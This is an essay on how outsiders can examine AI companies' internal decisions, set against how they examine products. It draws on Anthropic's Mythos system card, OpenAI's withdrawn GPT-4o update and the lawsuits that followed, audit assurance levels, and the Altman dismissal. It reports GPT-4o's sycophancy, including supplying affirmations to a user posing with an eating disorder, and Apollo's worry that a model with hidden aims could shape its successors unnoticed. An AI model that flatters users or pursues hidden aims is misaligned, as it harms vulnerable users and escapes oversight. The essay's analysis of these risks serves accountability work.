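# Outside scrutiny of decision-making inside AI companies, compared with scrutiny of their products

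## Company decisions, company products and who can examine each

An AI model is a computer program trained on large amounts of data to write text, produce software code or carry out other tasks. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them as products. Anyone with access can test these models, and journalists, courts and regulators can examine them much as they would any other product.

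The same companies also choose which models to train, which to keep for their own use, what safeguards to add, how much to spend and what to release. An internal decision is a choice of this kind made by executives, a board or a safety committee, and deliberation is the discussion, advice and dissent that precede it. A user can discover without the company's help that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But the user would need internal documents or accounts from people who were there to learn whether an employee warned about the advice before launch and how executives responded.

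Some researchers have long wanted outsiders to have a part in internal decisions as well. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) proposed that outside findings should inform a developer's choices from the start, including whether to train a model at all. The paper also proposed that these findings should continue to inform choices after release, when a company might tighten safeguards or recall the model.

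### Claude Mythos Preview, from training to withholding

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model for general use. It still published a lot about the model, so this is a fair case for seeing how far an outsider can follow a company's decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long. Developers publish system cards with their models to report tests and safeguards.

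Anyone can read the card's training section, which describes the kinds of data Anthropic used, how it filtered them and what behaviour it was aiming for. The section doesn't give a date, budget or reason for the decision to train. Any record Anthropic keeps of that decision stays inside the company.

The next step was internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before opening it to staff at large. The review went well, and staff had an early version from February 24. Anthropic published the review's findings and limitations six weeks later, on April 7. By then, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), employees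 were using the model heavily for coding, research, security work and model training, in some settings without frequent human involvement. Anthropic also gave the model itself to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.

The update is a risk report, a company's written assessment of the risks from its models and practices, which outsiders sometimes review. Anthropic rated the risk of harmful autonomous action by the model as very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which no user could have found by testing the model. It cut some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the model or would expose commercial secrets for too little public benefit. Anthropic's technical staff can read the full text.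 The company also promised it to some external reviewers and said it would ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. One cut is in Anthropic's argument that the absence of warning signs in earlier models is evidence about this one, so public readers cannot check all of that argument.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out publicly which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. One threshold, which was harder to judge, is a model that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos did not cross it, but treated the decision as fairly close and was less confident than for any earlier model. Mythos's abilities had risen faster than the previous trend, and after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed this to human research rather than AI assistance. The forum post *excerpts and notes on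 mythos model card* reproduces a passage in which the company calls this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". The details are sensitive, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word.

The card's overview of the process does not mention any advice from a safety committee on the release. Anthropic writes there that "we decided", without saying who took part, what they recommended or whether anyone disagreed. Outsiders could see any minutes or memos only with Anthropic's permission, through a legal demand or through a leak.

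Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is public, and so are its stated reasons. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. That skill is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic limited the model to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the published rules.

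### Outcomes, rules, deliberations and the ways to reach them

Outsiders might want to see three things: outcomes, decision rules and deliberations. Outcomes are what the company did, such as training, delaying or withholding a model. Decision rules are the standards the company says it will use to choose, such as the thresholds in a safety framework. Deliberations are the arguments and advice that lead to the choice. For Mythos, the outcome and the rules are public. But the rules did not determine the outcome, so most of the explanation lies in the deliberations, and Anthropic has published only a few sentences of those.

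A company can disclose any of these by publishing them, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require disclosure of some safety information. Disclosure reaches the most readers, but the company writes the text.

In an audit, an outsider examines non-public systems and records against a standard and reports a conclusion. The public usually sees the conclusion and has to trust the auditor about the evidence. In an interrogation, an outsider questions the people who took part in a decision and can press them on their answers. Lawsuits offer the strongest version, because during discovery each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. But lawsuits tend to come late, after someone has suffered a loss or a dispute has begun.

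The independence of outside scrutiny depends on who controls it. Anderljung and colleagues list four things a developer must give up some control over: who the examiners are and how they are paid, which questions and methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. In practice, whoever grants access can veto an examination. If the company can also stop examiners from telling anyone what they found, a damning finding may not lead to any change.

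### How outsiders examine products

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users, so they send the model requests and study its answers. A few get earlier or deeper access, generally under confidential contracts. Public testing is good at finding faults and requires no permission, but it cannot show which faults the company already knew about.

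Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, produce scores that are hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies. Twelve published results on their model's abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. Only four of the 13 both tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

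Regulators can also use consumer-protection law to act against misleading claims about a product, and an injured person can seek damages under liability law, for instance on the ground that the company failed to take reasonable care. A negligence case about a product can extend to the company's internal conduct, since what counts as reasonable depends partly on what the company knew. Brundage and colleagues point out that the standard is still unsettled for advanced AI, so firms that adopt these systems cannot be sure what a court will later call negligent. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about abilities because a published risk may strengthen a future claim against them, and that copyright suits deter them from describing their training data.

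The Index is the best available measure of how much companies publish. Its makers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover the resources behind its flagship model, the model itself and its use. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the result. The scores below come from the paper and two summaries by the same team, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

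| Company | Score out of 100 | Who prepared the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
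| xAI | 14 | Index team |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Harder questions account for part of the fall. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine carried over unchanged. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they predate the Mythos documents by almost a year.

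The Index measures internal decisions only crudely. Wan and colleagues added indicators about the companies as organisations, and found that three companies published an organisation chart for the teams behind their flagship model, two published the model's cost, and seven published thresholds for unacceptable risk. Another indicator covers whether an internal or external body reviews the model before deployment, but none of the hundred covers what that body advised. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that it publishes a great deal, but does not measure the quality of its decisions.

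### Models that never become products

Every method of examining products requires someone outside the company to have access to them. If a company keeps a model for its own work, no customer can complain about it and no journalist can test it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, centres its argument on this problem. It uses "internal deployment" slightly more narrowly than usual, to mean systems available only to the organisation that developed them.

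Testing the public model is not a substitute for examining the internal one, which may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Staff may also use the internal model to build the next one, the company's most valuable task. Stix and colleagues expected the incentive to do this to grow, because a company that automates its own researchers pulls further ahead. It may then prefer to release less so that competitors learn less. They feared that a model with hidden aims could gain influence over its successors unnoticed, or that a company could gather great power before governments knew.

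The report is weaker as a description of what companies were doing in 2025. It acknowledges a significant information gap and says that no public evidence showed whether or not companies were applying internal models with minimal scrutiny. This is hardly a fault of the research, since missing evidence is the problem the report describes, but it means the argument is about what could happen unseen. The report also examines more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public release, and a few mentioned internal use explicitly. The wording of the law may therefore be less of an obstacle than the difficulty of knowing what to apply it to.

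*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators cannot tell on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, and that they would need some of that information to know what to demand. A company may also describe an internal system already in use as research, which would place it outside the rules. The paper argues that internal use matters even to people who care only about released products, because what a company does with its internal models now determines which products appear later, and when.

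Proposals for closing the gap mostly involve documentation. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say such documents should cover the model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Companies could publish some of this information and share some privately with regulators. Anthropic partly followed this approach with Mythos. It reviewed the model before wide internal use and published a card even though it was not selling the model to the public, but the card came out after weeks of internal use, on a date that Anthropic chose.

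### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think publication will never be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors with deep access to non-public information check companies' safety and security claims and examine each company as a whole.

The paper's main reason is "abstraction error", its term for when an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. An auditor may approve the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs elsewhere. The company may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can still do harm as part of a system that chains many actions. The public service may be secure while the servers that hold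 the model are not, and a thief who copies the model gets it without its safeguards. The paper gives no count of how often such errors happen, but it cites thefts of research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, which includes how the company decides what to develop and deploy. Understanding governance also helps auditors assess the other evidence. For example, an auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what pressure that person was under, can better judge how far to trust it.

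Every audit requires some trust, so the paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, given what the auditor could access and how much the auditor relied on the company's own statements.

Limited assurance (AAL-1) is an audit of one system that takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests several versions of the model, with and without its filters, reads a small set of internal documents and interviews key staff about reporting lines. This can reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor largely takes the company's word that practice matches the documents, that no undisclosed systems or training runs exist, and that nobody is concealing anything. The paper describes a review of Anthropic's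 sabotage risk report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as one of the first audits at this level.

At moderate assurance (AAL-2), auditors begin to see how a company deliberates. The audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions, and interview staff across the safety, security, policy and product teams to find out how practice differs from policy. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They also verify most or all of the company's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a given activity is safe enough. They must still trust that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they could miss a secret training run.

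High assurance (AAL-3) would keep a lead auditor in place for years, with authority to examine any system, process or decision. Auditors would review training runs, deployments and exceptions to safety rules as they happened, and would have continuous access to internal communications about safety. Records of computing use should expose a large hidden training run. The auditors' remaining assumptions would mostly be about the checks themselves: that the monitoring works, that nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

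Very high assurance (AAL-4) is modelled on arms control. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, rely on logs that reveal tampering and take hardware samples apart. The findings should hold even if the audited party is rich and determined to cheat, so the proposed uses include checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would still have to trust that well-studied cryptography has no unknown weakness and that nobody has invented a method of evasion that the designers of the checks did not foresee.

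Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier, and recommend that the most advanced developers reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being, but thought both might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some companies have since brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems, documents and staff.

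Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they stand to gain from its proposal for auditing AI companies. The paper acknowledges that the way auditors are paid is a weak point. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and the paper attributes such failures to audit firms earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. It recommends that AI auditing move away from direct payment by the audited company before the auditing business grows much bigger. Even a well-funded, independent audit would leave most of the deliberation private. The board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while everyone else would read a summary or a redacted version.

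## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what users saw and what the company had decided

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. Some of OpenAI's own testers had been uneasy about the update, and the company had released it anyway. Users could see the flattery for themselves, but they learned about the testers' unease and the company's decision only because OpenAI chose to publish that information.

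### What users saw

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

Complaints began almost at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report of a more worrying case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

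OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Within about four days, users had established how the model behaved, without needing anyone's permission. But they could not find out why it had changed, or whether anyone at OpenAI had expected the change. Once the rollback was complete, they could no longer test the faulty version and had to rely on screenshots and saved conversations.

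### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback, and it promised better training and more testing. The post did not mention any concern raised before the release. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and said several journalists were already looking into the story.

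On 2 May OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the checks an update went through before release and the results for this one.

| Check | What it involved | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of whether a malicious user could do direct harm, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
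| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Outsiders could read the rule but could not find out that OpenAI had no test for it.

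In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to the May account, OpenAI added a score for this update based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI had tested this and several other changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

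OpenAI then described its decision to launch the update. Test results were good and users were happy with it, but some expert testers had subjective misgivings. The company launched it because of the users' response, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". Willison was delighted with the new account and compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service outage.

### What OpenAI's own account can prove

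OpenAI's admission that testers had doubts is believable, partly because a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. Later reporting also supports it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters the team had said before the release that the new version felt off.

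The two versions differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers' formal feedback was vaguer than their conversation on Slack. The difference matters because overriding a warning that named the problem is harder to excuse than overriding vague unease. The dated messages would probably settle the question, but outsiders have not seen them.

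OpenAI's published account also doesn't fully explain why the company launched the update. It mentions positive signals from users but includes no figures from the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test were also more likely to come back to the new version every day, and that the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That may be so, but returning users are also good for business, and readers can't tell from the published account how much that counted.

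OpenAI also decided what period its account of the problem would cover. It described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". The Times found that this version, from late March, had also been sycophantic, and that OpenAI went back to it because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. In March, he and other company leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Outsiders were better placed to judge the restored version's behaviour, since they could still use it, but the trade-off behind OpenAI's choice was another internal matter.

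The investigation also has weaknesses. Some employees spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Readers can't question them or see the messages they described. Still, the reporters could ask about things OpenAI had left out.

In its May account, OpenAI does not say who made the decision, how many testers objected or whether anyone proposed a delay. It writes "we decided", as Anthropic did about Mythos. The statement of 29 April had left out a warning, and readers could not have known that. If OpenAI had published nothing further, the public might not have learned of the warning until an employee talked. OpenAI was also under pressure to explain a fault that a great many people had already seen. A bad decision about a model used only inside the company would not create that pressure.

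At the end of its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Anyone can check the announcements, but it is much harder to find out whether a tester's objection has since stopped a launch. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

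### How a complaint about a product becomes a demand for records

Lawsuits can uncover material that a company has not volunteered. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and Altman over their son's death by suicide. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The case concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and changes to the rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users in crisis, not the sycophantic update, which came two weeks after Adam died on 11 April.

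Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raine family, quotes at length from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations cannot show what OpenAI knew when it designed the model, which matters for negligence, so the complaint also describes what executives allegedly did. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing, overrode recommendations to delay the launch and put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. They say that five days before the launch the company replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025.

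The complaint also shows how much the family did not know. The defendants include ten "John Doe" employees who allegedly took part in the decision to bypass safety testing, and ten "John Doe" investors who allegedly pressed for speed. The Raines promise to supply the real names when they learn them. They claim personal knowledge only of themselves and their own acts, and plead everything else "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a party believes but has not yet proved.

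To prove it, they need the internal records and sworn testimony that discovery can produce. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, wrote that they expected to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release, Gizmodo reported. In a petition now attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers in related cases estimated that preparing eight lawsuits for trial would require testimony from at least 20 of the company's personnel and terabytes of documents and electronic records.

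Some records are easier to get than others. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of a man she accused of stalking her, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported. The deadline was eight days after she sued. But chat logs record how someone used the product. A request for launch memos or safety objections covers far more people and documents, so the company can dispute more of it. Even when a company hands such material over, the public may not see it. In their petition, the lawyers anticipated "complex protective orders", which limit who may read the documents and how they may use them. A settlement can also end a case before a jury hears the evidence.

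The fear of lawsuits that Wan and colleagues described may also make voluntary accounts rarer, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote an admission like OpenAI's that it heard a warning and launched anyway.

### Allegations and where the cases stand

Many of the later complaints also describe internal decisions. According to Fortune (2025), seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI made a similar but narrower admission about the April update, conceding that some testers had found it slightly off. That does not prove that OpenAI knowingly released a dangerous model.

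Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. It quotes an employee who said that staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Lawyers write a complaint before discovery in their own case, so they often rely on what insiders have already said elsewhere about internal matters.

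OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decision-making. Unless the relevant records are released, readers have only the two sides' conflicting accounts.

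On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated 12 cases, including Raine, so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The court paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause the two sides still had to discuss unresolved requests for documents in good faith, but neither could ask a judge to enforce one. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

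In July lawyers told the California court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last for years. In October eight state attorneys general also filed suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the states' suits, so they are better read as one coordinated set of allegations than as eight independent investigations.

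*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the California group had reached 33 cases by 1 December and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. Winning that argument might not protect OpenAI's internal records, because the families also claim negligence, and what staff knew and told executives could matter even more to that claim.

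## The dismissal of Sam Altman: a private review and questions under oath

The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are still trying to get records of what its executives knew. Elon Musk's lawyers got internal records from OpenAI in an earlier lawsuit and questioned its leaders under oath. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024 over its change from a charity to a profit-making business. Some of the most revealing evidence in his case was instead about the board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 and its decision four days later to rehire him.

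The dismissal was about who would make decisions about OpenAI's models, and one of the complaints behind it concerned the safety review of a new model. Outsiders could not have learned any of this by testing ChatGPT. They have had to rely on the board's statement on the day, a March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, and the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which began to come out almost two years after the dismissal.

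### The board's statement

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023), but gave no example.

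Brockman resigned the same day. Hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, unless the board resigned. After Altman returned, most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The public still did not know what he had allegedly been less than candid about.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board set up a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review. According to OpenAI (2023), the pair interviewed several leading law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale. The firm started work on 8 December. It read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published the results as a six-paragraph summary.

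WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It judged that the board's statement accurately described the directors' decision and reasons. The directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it told investors and customers. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The firm concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

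This is more than the public knew before. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but OpenAI didn't publish the firm's findings on the main question, which was whether they were right to. The conclusion about his conduct suggests that the lawyers did look into this, but a reader can't tell which conduct they had in mind or how serious they thought it was. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, 2024).

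There may be no full report to publish. OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted one, but OpenAI's account mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, later found that there was no written report. If so, Taylor and Summers received the full findings orally, and there is no document to leak or demand. OpenAI has not said how much the other directors heard before they expressed full confidence in Altman.

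Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that boards like law firms' investigations because attorney-client privilege protects the problems the firms find. He added that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

WilmerHale's lawyers seem to have had far better access than most outside evaluators of AI models get. But OpenAI's board picked the firm, received its conclusions and decided what to publish, so the review was weak on most of the kinds of independence that Anderljung and colleagues list. A comment on the forum post *An OA update* relays a rumour that the investigators did not offer witnesses confidentiality. If true, it would matter a good deal, because many of the witnesses worked for Altman, who was chief executive again by the time the interviews began.

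### How a lawsuit opens a company's records

In a lawsuit, by contrast, the company's opponent asks the questions and a judge can order answers. In the United States, discovery usually begins after a judge has let at least some of the claims go ahead. Either side can also subpoena people outside the case, ordering them to hand over documents or testify. Musk's lawyers subpoenaed Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and was not a defendant.

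The two sides in a lawsuit often disagree about what is relevant. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the link to Altman's dismissal was not obvious. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, ruled that the dismissal was relevant, but Sutskever's lawyer still objected repeatedly to questions about the details.

Lawyers can also miss documents because they don't ask for them. Sutskever had written one memo criticising Altman and another criticising Brockman. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained that he had never received the Brockman memo, Sutskever's lawyer answered that Molo's team had known about it and never requested it.

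In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before the trial. A judge is not normally present, but a court reporter records every word, and lying is a crime. Molo questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, and lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft, another defendant, could also question him. Federal rules normally limit a deposition to seven hours.

A witness's lawyer can object to a question, but the witness usually still has to answer, and a judge can decide later whether to allow the answer as evidence. Lawyers are supposed to tell witnesses not to answer only in rare cases, but Sutskever's lawyer did so several times, including when Sutskever was asked what his stake in OpenAI was worth. Molo argued that the figure mattered because it could show bias. Seven months later, Sutskever disclosed in court that the stake was worth about $7 billion, according to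 WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer secret if their purpose is to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and giving an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. OpenAI could therefore try to withhold what WilmerHale told the committee, but Musk could still demand the emails and memos that the firm had read. Sutskever could also be asked about the events he had described to WilmerHale.

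Sutskever's lawyer designated his whole deposition "attorneys' eyes only" under the protective order in Musk's case, which normally keeps a transcript even from the people who are suing. The lawyers had also agreed to return their copies of Sutskever's memo about Altman within three days.

The public sees such material mainly when a party files it with the court or uses it at trial. American courts presume that these records are open, so a party must give a reason to keep one secret. Part of Sutskever's deposition was public by 2 November 2025, when *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) described it. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* reported that thousands more pages became public before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Toner, McCauley and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

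At trial, lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses, often with leading questions that invite a yes or a no. They can confront a witness with an old message or with deposition testimony that differs from the witness's answer, and everyone in the courtroom, including jurors and reporters, can hear the exchange. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026, and the court released many of the exhibits to the public as the lawyers used them.

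### What the lawsuit made public

The table lists the main things about the dismissal that outsiders learned, or first had under oath, because Musk sued.

| What emerged | How | Time after the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| At the independent directors' request, Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
| Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her claims with others involved | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
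| Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with him | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
| The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders the weekend after the dismissal | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
| Murati testified that Altman had said a new model did not need a safety board's review | Trial testimony | About 2½ years |
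| Murati exchanged text messages with Altman and with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, during the crisis | Trial exhibits | About 2½ years |

Journalists had already reported some of this from unnamed sources, as The Wall Street Journal did in a long account of the dismissal in March 2025. But lawyers can't cross-examine an anonymous source, and readers rarely see the documents behind a news story.

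Some of the new evidence supports WilmerHale's findings. The firm had found that the directors acted in haste and without a full inquiry, and Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience. WilmerHale had also found that the directors did not foresee the upheaval, and Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. At the trial he said he had later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he did not want the company to be destroyed.

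Testimony in the lawsuit also helped explain the phrase "consistently candid". Toner testified that there had been "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever confirmed in court that his memo had accused Altman of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

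The most important addition on how OpenAI decided what was safe to release concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model it announced in November 2023. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed models before release. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the safety board. Murati testified that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

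A reader of OpenAI's summary would not have learned that a safety review was involved. The summary gives the finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety". That could still be right. The directors may have cared about the alleged lie and not much about the model, in which case the matter was one of trust, as Taylor said.

### What questioning did to the accusations

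Sutskever's memo looks less damning after his answers to OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy. He told her he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against that. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had relied on Murati and believed her.

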